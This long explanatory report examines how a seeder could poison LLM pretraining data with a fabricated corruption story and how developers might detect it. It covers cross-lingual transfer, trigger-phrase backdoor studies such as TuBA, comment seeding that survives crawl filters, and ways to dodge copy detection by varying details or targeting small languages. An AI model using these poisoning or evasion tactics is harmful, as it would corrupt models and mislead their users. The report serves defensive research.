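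Collapsing copies within each language first would help. If only one German version remained and the next three neighbours each had a similarity of 0.55, the average would fall to 0.61 and the score would rise to 1.31. But four surviving versions in each language would bring the score back to about 1.

### Accuracy by language

The table shows how often one encoder in *Unsupervised Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Parallel Corpus Mining* (2021) found the correct translation of a sentence, next to the number of documents in FineWeb2.

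| Language | Correct translation found | Documents in FineWeb2 |
|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 95.6% | 3.0 million |
| Hindi | 94.7% | 22.1 million |
| Tamil | 69.4% | 5.5 million |
| Nepali | 20.6% | 4.9 million |
| Kazakh | 18.6% | 3.3 million |
| Mongolian | 8.2% | 1.6 million |

These differences probably arose because the encoder had trained on far more translated sentences in Icelandic than in Kazakh. The amount of web text doesn't explain them, since Kazakh has slightly more. Another encoder in the same comparison reached 46.1% for Kazakh and 45.0% for Icelandic. Encoders with broader training, such as LaBSE, have narrowed the gap, but a developer would still need to measure accuracy in each language before relying on any of them.

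These tests also use real translations. If the seeder's language model instead writes a separate article in each language, the German and English articles retell one story and may be harder to match than translations. The systems in SemEval-2025 Task 7 also scored lower when they had to search across languages.

### Does a claim seeded in one language affect answers in another?

If a model could easily use a claim from English text to answer in Persian, the seeder would have little reason to translate. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* by controlling what a model could learn from each language. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and trained it further on 60 billion tokens of Persian. In some runs, they first removed text about the subjects of 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein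 died.

The model then had to choose the right answer from five similar ones. The table covers only facts that each model got right in English.

| Persian training text | Correct in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| Every sentence naming the subject removed | 39.9% |
| Only sentences naming both the subject and the answer removed | 48.9% |
| All text kept | 59.7% |

Some knowledge carried over from English, since 39.9% is well above the 27.5% for a model with no Persian training. But most facts did not transfer. The third row also shows that it is hard to remove a claim by deleting only the sentences that state it. Oji and colleagues think the model learned the connection from the surrounding text.

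Transfer depended heavily on how often the English text mentioned the subject. Subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions hardly transferred, while those with between 100,000 and 10 million reached 46 to 51%. If 500 English articles each named the Varn Bridge once or twice, they would probably have little effect on answers in Persian, so the seeder would do better to publish in Persian too.

This model was small, and Persian and English use different scripts, but size may not be the main obstacle. *ECLeKTic* (2025) tests models on facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. Larger Qwen 2.5 models answered more questions correctly overall but were no better at transferring what they knew to other languages. A document's gradient has been found to align more closely with its translation's in more capable models, but partial alignment doesn't guarantee that a model can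 use a fact in both languages.

Poisoned behaviour can transfer between languages much more easily. A backdoor attack trains a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a certain trigger. In *TuBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BLOOM, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, on 5,000 instructions with answers in each of 12 languages. In one language, they added the sentence "I like this topic." to a fifth of the instructions and replaced their answers with a hateful reply. These examples made up only 1.7% of the training data.

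The attack worked over 99% of the time in the poisoned language, but its effect on other languages varied. Poisoning Portuguese and Vietnamese raised the average success rate across all 12 languages to 71.3%, with rates above 98% in English, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. In another test, where the poisoned answers promoted an airline, poisoning Spanish and Indonesian produced rates above 95% in English, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese and Chinese, but the attack did not carry over well to German, Russian, Japanese, Korean or Thai. He and colleagues report an average success rate of 99% across 26 languages with GPT-4o.

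Other models give very different results. *Char-mander Use mBackdoor! A Study of Cross-lingual Backdoor Attacks in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) covers six languages and reports transfer rates of 71.6% for Gemma 7B, 18.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and 13.5% for Aya 8B. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports no transfer in a simplified repeat of TuBA on three small models.

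None of these attacks closely resembles the Varn campaign. They teach the model one fixed response to a trigger, which is simpler than learning who bribed whom, and the attacker controls the answers in the fine-tuning data. The experiments on facts are therefore a better guide to web text, and they suggest that a seeder needs articles in each target language.

### Honest translations

A developer who linked translations across languages would find mostly innocent ones. Companies translate their product pages, and news agencies publish in several languages. Brian Thompson and colleagues concluded in 2024 that machine translation accounted for a large share of web text in languages with little data. In 1,320 of FineWeb2's 1,868 combinations of language and script, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A filter that kept each Bible passage in only one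 language would delete much of the text in hundreds of others.

Developers also add translations on purpose. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) translated about 155 million English web documents into 36 languages, producing 4.8 trillion tokens. The Maltese part is 182 times as large as the Maltese text in HPLT 3.0, a major collection of ordinary web text.

The translated text is useful for training. In five languages, models trained on the translations needed about 28 billion tokens to match models trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary web text, though Idahl and colleagues caution that the whole gain could come from better English source pages. Models trained on native text still did better on Norwegian idioms and questions about Norwegian culture. A filter that kept only one version of each document across all languages would discard useful training data, because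 it would delete at least 35 of every 36 translations.

The same process can spread a seeded story. Idahl and colleagues selected English documents by quality, not by topic or truth. If ten English Varn articles got into the sample, the translation software could turn them into 360 without the seeder translating anything. Some languages have output from two or three translation systems, so the total could reach 570.

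This is easier to fix than translation by a seeder, because each translated document keeps the identifier of its English source. A developer who finds a seeded English article can delete all its translations without using an encoder. That link could disappear if someone republished the translations on the web and a later crawl collected them as ordinary pages.

### 500 articles in each of 20 languages

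Suppose the seeder publishes 500 differently worded Varn articles in each of 20 languages, or 10,000 in total. An encoder matches every copy in 15 of the languages. In the other five, it matches only half the articles to one another and none to articles in other languages.

| Articles left after each step | 15 well-covered languages | 5 poorly covered languages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | 7,500 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
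| MinHash within each language | About 7,500 | About 2,500 | About 10,000 |
| Collapsing by meaning within each language | 15 | 1,255 | 1,270 |
| Collapsing by meaning across languages | 1 | 1,255 | 1,256 |

Nearly all the reduction comes from comparing articles within each language. The last step removes only 14 more articles, and if it also applied to honest translations, it would remove a huge amount of useful text. Almost all the remaining articles are in the five languages where the encoder works badly.

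Comparing across languages matters more if the seeder publishes 500 separate stories, each once in every language. That would again produce 10,000 articles, but no copies within any language. A perfect filter would keep all 10,000 if it compared articles only within each language, and 500 if it also compared them across languages. The Pravda network, with sites in 47 languages, could use either pattern.

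A developer could avoid some of the damage by using cross-language matches to flag stories for investigation instead of deleting them. An ordinary translated page usually has one version in each language, often on the same site. A story with hundreds of versions in each of 20 languages, on unrelated sites, would be much more unusual.

### Why small languages are easier to saturate

The same 500 articles make up a much larger share of a small corpus. The last column below assumes that one in 10,000 existing documents in each language is about corruption in public works.

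| Language | Documents in FineWeb2 | Seeded articles as a share of all documents | Seeded articles as a share of documents on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 496 million | 1 in 992,000 | 1% |
| Icelandic | 3.0 million | 1 in 6,000 | 62% |
| Welsh | 0.83 million | 1 in 1,700 | 86% |

The seeder would need about 82,000 articles to make up the same share of German text as of Icelandic text. The difference is smaller for text about the Varn Bridge, because hardly anyone else has written about it in any language. Small languages therefore help a seeder most with broader claims, such as that the whole government is corrupt. Developers can also increase a model's exposure to the narrative by repeating scarce text, as they did with Latvian in the European model described earlier.

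FineWeb2 has an extra filter for small languages, but it is meant to remove pages that the classifier has assigned to the wrong language, so fluent Welsh articles would pass it. He et al. warn that developers design most data filters for languages with plenty of text, so an attacker could start in a less scrutinized language and still affect users of others. The experiments on facts suggest that a false claim would mostly stay in the language the seeder used, but it could still make the model's answers badly wrong for speakers of that language.

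Adding clean translated text could dilute the seeded articles. If a developer combined the Maltese text in HPLT 3.0 with all the Maltese text in MultiSynt/MT, each original article's share would fall to about 1/183 of what it was. This would help only if the English source documents didn't contain the same narrative.

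## How can a seeded passage be found inside otherwise original documents?

Every Varn article so far has been entirely about the bridge. A seeder can instead add a few sentences to pages that other people wrote, such as the comments below a recipe, a holiday diary or a phone review. These pages share only the added remark about bribed inspectors, so a filter that compares whole documents has almost nothing to match.

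A developer has to compare pieces of text smaller than whole documents to find the seeded passage. This takes more storage and computation, and it is also difficult because legitimate pages often share passages.

### How often a comment reaches the training data

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment planted on someone else's page would end up in training data. To avoid harming real sites, they worked on saved copies of Common Crawl pages. They replaced existing comments with their own, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the tools behind Olmo 3's web data. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies together the shares of pages that pass each stage.

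| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages with planted text that reached them, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, so the planted text made little difference. Graf and colleagues also ran document-level deduplication, which did not affect survival.

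The 0.13% applies to a page picked at random from the crawl. If the seeder posted only on pages with comments, about 4% of the comments would survive. Ten thousand Varn comments would then put the story into roughly 400 training documents.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of documents in the Olmo 3 web dataset (0.067%). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of the finished dataset. Reaching 0.13% would also require a comment on every page that has a comment section.

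The estimate may be too high. In a larger count of pages with comments, only about 23% let people post without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the overall figure to about 0.03%. Sites may also block automated posts in ways that aren't visible in a saved page. Another developer's filters could give a different result.

Outsiders can rarely get text into saved pages through adverts, because the adverts load only when a browser runs the page's code. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots in saved pages and found no text adverts.

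### Rewriting pages does not remove the claim

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives this by having GPT-4o mini paraphrase pages one paragraph at a time. Random characters survived in 1.2% of pages, but fluent claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%.

Rewriting can also help a seeder who copied the same passage everywhere without rewording it. If the same Varn comment appears on 400 pages, the rewriting model will probably give it many different wordings. A developer who rewrites pages should therefore search for copied passages first.

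### Why a page's embedding hides the passage

Suppose a program embeds each page by averaging the unit-length embeddings of its 20 passages. Two pages share one passage, the Varn comment. Different passages are unrelated, so their cosine similarity is 0.

- The comment contributes 1/20 to each average. It is the only passage that matches, so the product of the two averages is 1/20 × 1/20, or 1/400.
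- The squared length of each average is 20 × 1/400, or 1/20.
- The pages' cosine similarity is (1/400) / (1/20), or **0.05**.

In general, two pages of equal length that share *m* of their *k* passages have a similarity of *m*/*k*, so two 20-passage pages must share 18 passages to reach 0.9.

Real pages usually stay on one subject, which makes the problem worse. If the other 19 passages on each page have a similarity of 0.5 to one another, they reinforce each other in the average, and the similarity between the pages falls to about 0.005.

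Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove a general version of this effect. If *C* is the average cosine distance (1 minus similarity) between the *k* sentences of a text, the average similarity of those sentences to the text's embedding is

**√(1 − *C*(*k* − 1)/*k*)**

The formula also applies to passages. For 20 unrelated passages it gives 0.22, so a developer who already had the Varn comment and searched for it would get a stronger signal than one who compared two pages. But the signal would still be weak, and it would fall to about 0.07 on a page that otherwise stays on one subject, as in the example above.

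Many encoders process a whole text at once instead of averaging the embeddings of its passages. To test whether the result still holds for these encoders, Gao and colleagues joined groups of ten sentences and embedded each group as one text. The more varied the sentences, the further the group's embedding was from the sentences' own embeddings, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

Real encoders also rarely give unrelated texts a similarity of 0. In Gao and colleagues' measurements, sentences from the same collection had an average similarity of about 0.8 with one encoder and 0.2 with another. An extra 0.05 or less from a shared comment would therefore be hard to notice.

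Comments are at a further disadvantage because they usually come last. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compares the embedding of a full text with embeddings of its parts. For one OpenAI encoder, the similarity was 0.87 for the beginning and 0.73 for the end.

In *Lost in a Single Vector*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid a short piece of information in documents of different lengths and checked whether a search query about it ranked the right document first. With 32,000-token documents, one encoder succeeded only 8% of the time when it embedded each document whole, but over 64% of the time when it embedded chunks of 512 or 1,024 tokens separately and averaged the embeddings.

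This technique is convenient because it still produces only one embedding per document. It helps when someone has a query, but it would do little to match two pages that share a comment, because each page's average would still come mostly from other text.

Asking a language model to compare whole pages has a related weakness, because its similarity score can depend on where the pages differ. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) tested models on pairs of documents that differed in one sentence, and reports this effect in some models but almost none in GPT-Sol.

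### Embedding every passage

The obvious way to find a seeded passage is to compare passages instead of whole pages. The encoder processes the same text either way, so computing the embeddings takes about as long. But if each page has ten passages, a billion pages produce 10 billion embeddings. With 768 two-byte numbers per embedding, they take up about 15 terabytes instead of 1.5.

Comparing passages also takes longer than comparing whole pages, though a large developer could easily do it. With 10,000 embeddings in each k-means partition, as in the SemDeDup example, the program would need a million partitions. One pass over the data would take about 43 hours on one GPU, compared with 26 minutes for whole pages.

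A program should start a new passage wherever a comment begins, because unrelated text in the same passage lowers the similarity between copies. News trackers use passages of up to 100 words, but the average comment in Graf and colleagues' test would fill little more than a third of a passage that long. If the rest of each passage were unrelated text from the host page, two passages with the same comment would have a similarity of only about 0.26, by the same reasoning as before.

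*Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) distinguishes two ways to embed passages. A program can split the page first and embed each piece separately, or run the encoder over the whole page and then split the result. The second method preserves context from the rest of the page, which can help a search engine. It would probably make seeded passages harder to find, because the same comment would get different embeddings below a recipe and below a phone review.

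### Finding copied fragments

The suffix-array method that Lee and colleagues used could miss a seeded passage even if the seeder pastes the same words everywhere, because it needs a match of at least 50 tokens. A comment of 37.5 words has only about 49. Lowering the minimum would catch such a comment but also delete many more common phrases.

Olsen, Lison and colleagues (2026), in *FindMyText*, present a tool that tolerates small differences between copies. It has three steps:

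1. It hashes every four-word sequence in a text and keeps the smallest hash in each run of six. Any nine consecutive words that two texts share will produce at least one hash in common.
2. It looks up which documents contain the same hashes, and where.
3. It looks for a chain of at least five matching hashes that appear in the same order with nearly the same spacing. Scattered matches don't count.

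In a test on 50.7 million web pages, Olsen and colleagues hid lightly edited fragments of about half a page in unrelated text. They mixed these with texts that paraphrased or rearranged a page without sharing a long fragment. The tool found 99% of the hidden fragments with no false matches. But half the test items contained a real fragment, so the result is weak evidence of how many false matches the tool would produce in a corpus where almost nothing matches.

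Document embeddings scored close to 0 on the Wikipedia version of this test, where guessing would score 0.5, because they consistently gave the paraphrased articles higher similarity scores than the pages with a hidden fragment. Olsen and colleagues built the tool to find copyrighted text, so they count a paraphrase as a non-match. A developer looking for reworded narratives would want to find both paraphrases and hidden fragments.

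A search took about 0.45 seconds on a 64-core machine. That is fast enough to check a list of suspicious passages, but using every page in the collection as a query would take about 260 days on that machine.

Near-duplicate text alignment is a more general method for finding fragments. It returns every stretch of text in a collection that is similar enough to a query, wherever the stretch starts and ends. A page of 700 tokens contains 245,350 possible stretches, so indexing each one separately would be impractical.

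Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Duplicate Text Alignment under Weighted Jaccard Similarity*, explain how to use MinHash to avoid storing every stretch of a text separately. Adding one token to a stretch usually leaves its smallest hash unchanged, so an index can store neighbouring stretches with the same smallest hash as a single entry. The number of entries then grows roughly in proportion to the text's length rather than its square.

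Their contribution is to weight rare words more heavily than common ones. "I read about Einstein in a book" shares four words with "I studied Einstein through a book" and four with "I roamed about in a castle", and each pair has nine distinct words in total. When words like "in" and "about" count for almost nothing, the first pair scores about 0.5 and the second nearly 0.

Weighting should help with lightly edited Varn comments, which would still contain "Varn", "inspectors" and "bribed". But like any comparison of wording, it would rank a rebuttal above a full rewording. Zhang and colleagues' method also needs a query, so someone must already know about the passage.

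### What plagiarism research has measured

*Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (2022) describes how plagiarism researchers usually find borrowed passages in otherwise original work. A program splits two documents into small segments, finds similar pairs, joins neighbouring pairs into longer passages, and discards overlaps and very short matches.

PAN, a series of text analysis competitions, tested whether systems could find machine-paraphrased passages in scientific papers. Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues replaced paragraphs in some papers with paragraphs that language models had paraphrased from others (*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, 2025). Systems received the altered paper and the source paper, and had to match the paraphrased paragraphs to the originals.

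| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Shared word sequences | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Best embedding baseline | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Best participating team, by overall score | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Embedding each paragraph found most of the reworded passages that word matching missed. But over 40% of the text it flagged was flagged incorrectly, even though it compared only two papers at a time. Its recall fell to 0.45 on a dataset from 2012, partly because the plagiarized passages in that dataset did not follow paragraph boundaries.

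The researchers paired papers on similar subjects. Some papers contained paragraphs that a language model had paraphrased without using the other paper in the pair. One baseline flagged these paragraphs about twice as often as the real borrowings, apparently because it detected the shared subject rather than copying.

The 2026 competition was closer to a developer's task, because systems had to find the source papers among 100,000. In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models merge two to four papers into a new one. The best team searched for each sentence separately, using both shared words and embeddings, and combined the results. On average, its top ten results included 85% of the source papers. Comparing whole papers found 45% using embeddings and 58% using words.

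The winning team tried single sentences, passages of up to ten sentences, and whole documents, and single sentences worked best. This supports comparing small units, though scientific papers are an easy case because paraphrasing often leaves technical terms unchanged. The organisers also chose the 200 test papers partly because traces of their sources could be recovered. A comment about bribery has far fewer distinctive words, and a sentence like "They all took the money" can't be linked to Varn without its context.

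### Reprints in old newspapers

Historians face a similar problem with newspaper pages, which combine many unrelated items. Nineteenth-century American editors routinely reprinted pieces from other papers. *Viral Images* (2026) describes the Viral Texts project, which has identified over 100,000 clusters of reprinted passages. The project searches whole pages for overlapping word sequences, so it doesn't have to identify where each article begins.

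*Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) compared word matching with an encoder trained on pairs of reprinted articles. The encoder did much better at finding duplicates and could process 10 million articles on one GPU in hours. The reprints differed mainly because of scanning errors and editors' cuts, so the result can't be carried over to deliberately reworded text.

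*American Stories* (2023) reports a similar advantage for an encoder on newspaper front pages from one day in 1916. The comparison was possible only because the dataset's builders had first separated each page into articles. The method could not run on an older collection that stored each page as one block of text. A similar problem arises on the web when software merges an article and its comments into one text.

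### Keeping comments separate

Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software should treat comments differently from the main text. It could delete comments or apply separate, stricter filters to them. This looks practical because a few publishing systems account for most comment sections. WordPress alone was present on 85% of the pages with comments.

Deleting every comment would stop seeding through comments, but it would also remove many ordinary people's opinions and corrections. On a forum, nearly all the text comes from users, so there may be no main text to keep. It is better to store each comment as a separate, labeled passage and compare it with comments from other sites. Neither method would help if the seeder's paragraph were in the body of a guest article.

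Graf and colleagues also propose giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing snapshots of a page from different crawls to flag new user text. New comments are normal on a popular page, but it would be more suspicious if, between two crawls, hundreds of old, unrelated pages gained a passage about the same bridge. Site owners could help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating repetitive comments. Graf and colleagues have not tested how well any of these measures work.

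### Innocent repetition

Most passages that recur on different sites are harmless, such as software licences, famous quotations, author biographies and company press statements. Lee and colleagues found that 19.4% of the tokens in RealNews, a collection of news pages, were in repeated passages of at least 50 tokens. Many of the near-duplicates they examined there were news articles that appeared on several sites.

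Repeated text can distort a model even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language* (2025) warns that an advert printed day after day can make a model of newspaper language overestimate the links between the advert's words. A developer may therefore want to remove extra copies of a licence or an advert.

A developer could first match exact wording to find and set aside licences, quotations and biographies, which people usually copy verbatim. A specific claim that recurs on hundreds of unrelated pages in different words each time is more unusual and deserves investigation. This pattern doesn't prove that someone seeded the claim, because readers also thank bloggers in thousands of different ways, and many people may independently complain about the same government.

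### Cutting the passage or dropping the page

Removing only the seeded comment is usually better than deleting the whole page. If 400 Varn comments appear on separate pages of 20 passages each, deleting those pages would also remove 7,600 original passages. That is a small loss in a large corpus, but deleting 10 million such pages because they share a licence would remove 190 million.

False matches also do less damage when the program removes only the passage instead of the whole page. Dropping a page for each of the million false matches in the earlier search could remove 0.1% of a billion pages, ten times the share of text lost by cutting only the passages. Dropping whole pages would also let the seeder get the engineer's report about rust deleted from the training data by commenting on it.

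Cutting a seeded passage can make the text around it hard to follow. A reply such as "That's nonsense, the inquiry cleared them" makes little sense without the comment above it. If a fact-checker quotes the accusation, removing the quotation can leave a rebuttal without the claim it addresses. A program should therefore check the surrounding text before it cuts, and leave the passage in place if it is quoted in order to respond to it.

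The boundaries of a seeded passage can also be unclear. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) notes that exact boundaries mean less after heavy paraphrasing, because one paragraph may combine several sources or several paragraphs may expand on a single source. A comment has a clear beginning and end if the extraction software preserves them. If a seeder has spread the Varn story through a whole article, there may be no separate passage to remove, in which case the developer has to keep or drop the whole page.

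## How can manufactured agreement be told from a widely held view?

A developer who finds hundreds of passages making the same claim needs to know how many independent authors wrote them. One seeder may have produced them all, or hundreds of people may believe the claim and have written about it separately. The number of passages and their similarity are both poor guides to the number of authors, because a seeder can commission varied articles and honest people can write nearly the same thing.

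### Counting authors instead of texts

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information there is in answers that are not independent. Suppose *n* people estimate some quantity, their errors have variance *σ*², and any two people's errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The average of their estimates then has a variance of (*σ*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). The average of *m* independent estimates has a variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent estimates:

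**n_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)**

Statisticians call the divisor the design effect. For 1,000 articles with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 100.9, so the articles provide about as much evidence as 10 independent ones.

| Correlation | Effective number, 1,000 articles | Effective number, 10,000 articles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
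| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula has the same form as the one Kazdan and colleagues derived for documents that share a single meaning, but it uses *ρ*, which measures how far two authors' errors have a common cause, where theirs uses *a*, which measures how similarly two texts affect a model. The Varn articles could have a fairly low *a* because their wording varies, but their *ρ* is 1 because one seeder chose the accusation. A thousand residents who complain about the same traffic jam could have a high *a* and a low *ρ*. An investigator needs to know *ρ*, but methods that compare texts estimate something like *a*.

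Using a single average correlation for all the texts can also hide a few independent accounts. Suppose 40 residents wrote independently about bribery at Varn, in addition to the seeder's 10,000 articles. The average correlation across all pairs is about 0.99, so the formula gives an effective number of about 1. If the investigator first groups the texts by origin, the seeder counts as one source and the residents as 40, for a total of 41.

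Related sources are easy to mistake for independent ones. Alrashed and Orabona treat each public dataset that keeps a document as an independent vote for its quality. But two of the voting datasets are CulturaX and the multilingual version of C4, and CulturaX was built partly from the latter. If five datasets' votes had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they would count as only about 1.7 independent votes. The method still selected Arabic text that trained a slightly better model than the best single dataset, so correlated votes can help to judge quality. They would be much less useful for estimating how many people hold a view.

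### Does a follower's agreement count as evidence?

Philosophers disagree about whether people who got a belief from someone else add any evidence for it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered what a layperson should do when experts disagree, and warned against simply counting them. A follower who would repeat a leader's opinion whether it was true or false adds no evidence for it.

Suppose a local reporter is three times as likely to report bribery at Varn when it happened as when it didn't. One report then multiplies the odds of bribery by 3, and a report by a second reporter who investigated separately brings the combined factor to 9. A website that reprints everything the first reporter writes would have carried the story whether or not it was true, so its copy leaves the odds unchanged.

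David Coady rejects the general principle in *When experts disagree* (2006), arguing that Goldman's formal case rests on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unpersuasive. Jennifer Lackey has also argued that it is hard to define the kind of dependence that should make an opinion count for less. Most people who repeat a claim have some choice about whether to repeat it. For example, if an editor reprints 80% of true accusations and only 40% of false ones, a reprint doubles the odds that an accusation is true, even though the editor did no reporting.

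In *Belief dependence* (2019), Zach Barnett proposes judging agreement by how far someone could have predicted it in advance. If twenty people were certain to agree, their shared belief is only as much evidence as one person's. By this test, the 10,000 Varn articles count as one opinion at most, because the seeder's instructions guaranteed that the accusation would appear in all of them. The editor's reprint counts as some evidence, because the editor might have refused.

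This version seems the most useful for a developer because it makes independence a matter of degree and is based on how the texts were produced. But it is hard to apply, because a crawl contains the texts but not the instructions behind them.

The dispute is about whether a claim is true. How many people hold it is a separate question, and the two counts can be far apart:

| Texts | People who hold the view | Independent evidence for the claim |
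|---|---|---|
| 10,000 articles from one seeder | One, or none if the seeder is lying | One opinion at most |
| 10,000 signatures on one form letter | Up to 10,000 | Possibly very little |
| 10,000 residents who each describe what they saw | Up to 10,000 | Up to 10,000 reports |

### The illusion of consensus

People who read a sample of a cluster may not reliably notice that its texts have one origin. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) found in *The Illusion of Consensus* that people often give repeated reports too much weight even when they know where the reports come from.

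Each of the five experiments had 240 participants, divided into three groups. In the first experiment, one group read four invented news articles predicting that Japan's economy would keep improving, each citing a different expert, and one article predicting the opposite. Another group read the same five articles, but the four optimistic ones all cited the same expert. The third group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated their agreement with the optimistic forecast from 0 to 100.

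The table shows how many points higher the first two groups' ratings were than the last group's.

| Experiment | Four different sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| News articles, with readers naming the sources before rating | 14 | 11 |
| News articles, only readers who had said different sources are more believable | 20 | 14 |
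| News articles about a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

Readers had mostly noticed the repeated source, since they could pick out the cited experts from a list. In the first experiment, excluding those who couldn't made the effect larger. In the fourth, half the participants said beforehand that articles with different sources would be more believable, but even their ratings didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of agreement. With about 40 of these people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real six-point difference. The third experiment also gave some sign that readers partly discounted the repeated source, once Yousif and colleagues removed the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings.

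The exception was the bear sighting, where readers gave four articles quoting the same student no more weight than one. That is reasonable if only one student saw the bear. With an economic forecast, readers may assume that several journalists chose the same expert for good reason. Yousif and colleagues concede that this could be a sensible inference, and it is close to the argument that a follower's choice of leader carries information. So the experiments don't show that people are simply bad at counting sources.

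Someone labelling the Varn articles would therefore do better to ask who saw the money change hands than whether the accusation seems well supported. With the more general question, they would be likely to repeat the participants' mistake. If every article traces back to one unnamed witness, the case is like the bear's.

### Shared errors as a sign of copying

Database researchers face a related problem when websites disagree about a fact and some have copied from others. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example in which five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Two of the sources copied from a third, so a majority vote gives the wrong employer for three of the five people.

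Their solution relies on there usually being one right answer and many wrong ones. Two careful sources will often give the same right answer independently but will rarely make the same mistake. The method compares how likely two sources are to agree on a right answer, or on a wrong one, with and without copying. The calculation uses the error rate *ε*, the number of possible false values *n*, and the share *c* of a copier's values that are copied. The table uses the settings from their test on real data, *ε* = 0.2, *n* = 100 and *c* = 0.8.

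| Two sources give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | (1 − *ε*)² = 64% | 77% | × 1.2 |
| The same false value | *ε*²/*n* = 0.04% | 16% | × 400 |
| Different values | 36% | 7% | ÷ 5 |

If the initial probability of copying is 20%, one shared error raises it to 99%, while ten shared truths with no disagreements raise it to only 61%. Each shared truth is therefore weak evidence of copying, though the evidence adds up over a long list.

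Dong and colleagues tested the method on author lists for 1,263 computer science books from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed. They checked 100 books against the covers. A simple majority vote was right for 71, a vote that discounted copies for 83, and a version that also considered each store's accuracy and the similarity of the listed names for 89. These scores measure how often the method found the correct names, but nobody checked whether the stores it identified as copiers had really copied.

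They also simulated an attack that resembles seeding. Starting with 25 sources, of which 5 were independent, they added falsifiers that all gave the same false value for one fact. How many falsifiers it took to win depended on what they did elsewhere:

| Falsifiers' behaviour on other facts | Number needed to plant one false value |
|---|---|
| Copied everything from a source that was wrong half the time | More than 1,000 |
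| Copied 80% from that source and gave random values for the rest | About 500 |
| Copied 50% from that source and gave random values for the rest | 6 |
| Copied 80% from a source that was otherwise always right | 4 |

The numbers come from a tiny simulation, but the pattern should worry developers. If the Varn sites published accurate timetables and varied local news along with a single lie, they could look like a few reliable, independent publishers. Planting many lies is harder, and the falsifiers in the last row needed more than 700 sources to plant five.

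The method fits a list of book authors better than a news story, because a claim like "The inspectors took bribes" can only be true or false, and many people could make the same mistake independently. Small details are better evidence of copying. If 300 sites misspell an inspector's name in the same way, or give the same impossible date for a meeting, they almost certainly share a source. A common misconception is much weaker evidence, and Dong and colleagues adjust their model for false values that occur often. The seeder can avoid shared errors by having the language model invent a different sum, date and name for each article. Under the formula, each of those differences lowers the estimated probability of copying.

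### The 2017 net-neutrality comments

The best-documented real case comes from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In 2017 the FCC proposed repealing its net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging for faster delivery. It asked for public comments and received about 22 million.

Much of the repetition was obvious. Pew Research Center (2017) found that only 6% of the comments were unique and that the seven most common texts made up 38% of the total. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments arrived within the same second. Three of these batches contained versions of a message for keeping the rules, and the other six contained messages against them.

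Jeff Kao, a data scientist, looked for less obvious repetition and described his results on HackerNoon (2017). He used hashing to reduce the 22 million comments to 2,955,182 distinct texts, then represented each text by the average of its word embeddings and clustered the averages. This gave nearly 150 clusters and left fewer than 800,000 comments outside any campaign.

In the largest cluster that favoured repeal, nearly every comment was different. Kao lined them up and found that a program had produced 1.3 million comments from a single template by swapping synonyms. Such a template can be short, since 21 places with two choices each give 2.1 million combinations. Averaged word embeddings work well here because synonyms have similar embeddings and the rest of the text stays the same. The Varn articles would be harder to expose because they share no template that an investigator could write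 down and match.

Kao also read a random sample of 1,000 comments from outside the clusters and found only three that clearly supported repeal. He concluded that more than 99% of the truly unique comments favoured keeping the rules. That figure describes only people who cared enough to write their own comment, so it can't be used as an opinion poll. His analysis also showed that supporters of the rules were more likely to edit a form letter, which would have helped their comments count as unique. Kao disclosed that he had once clerked for an FCC commissioner who championed net neutrality.

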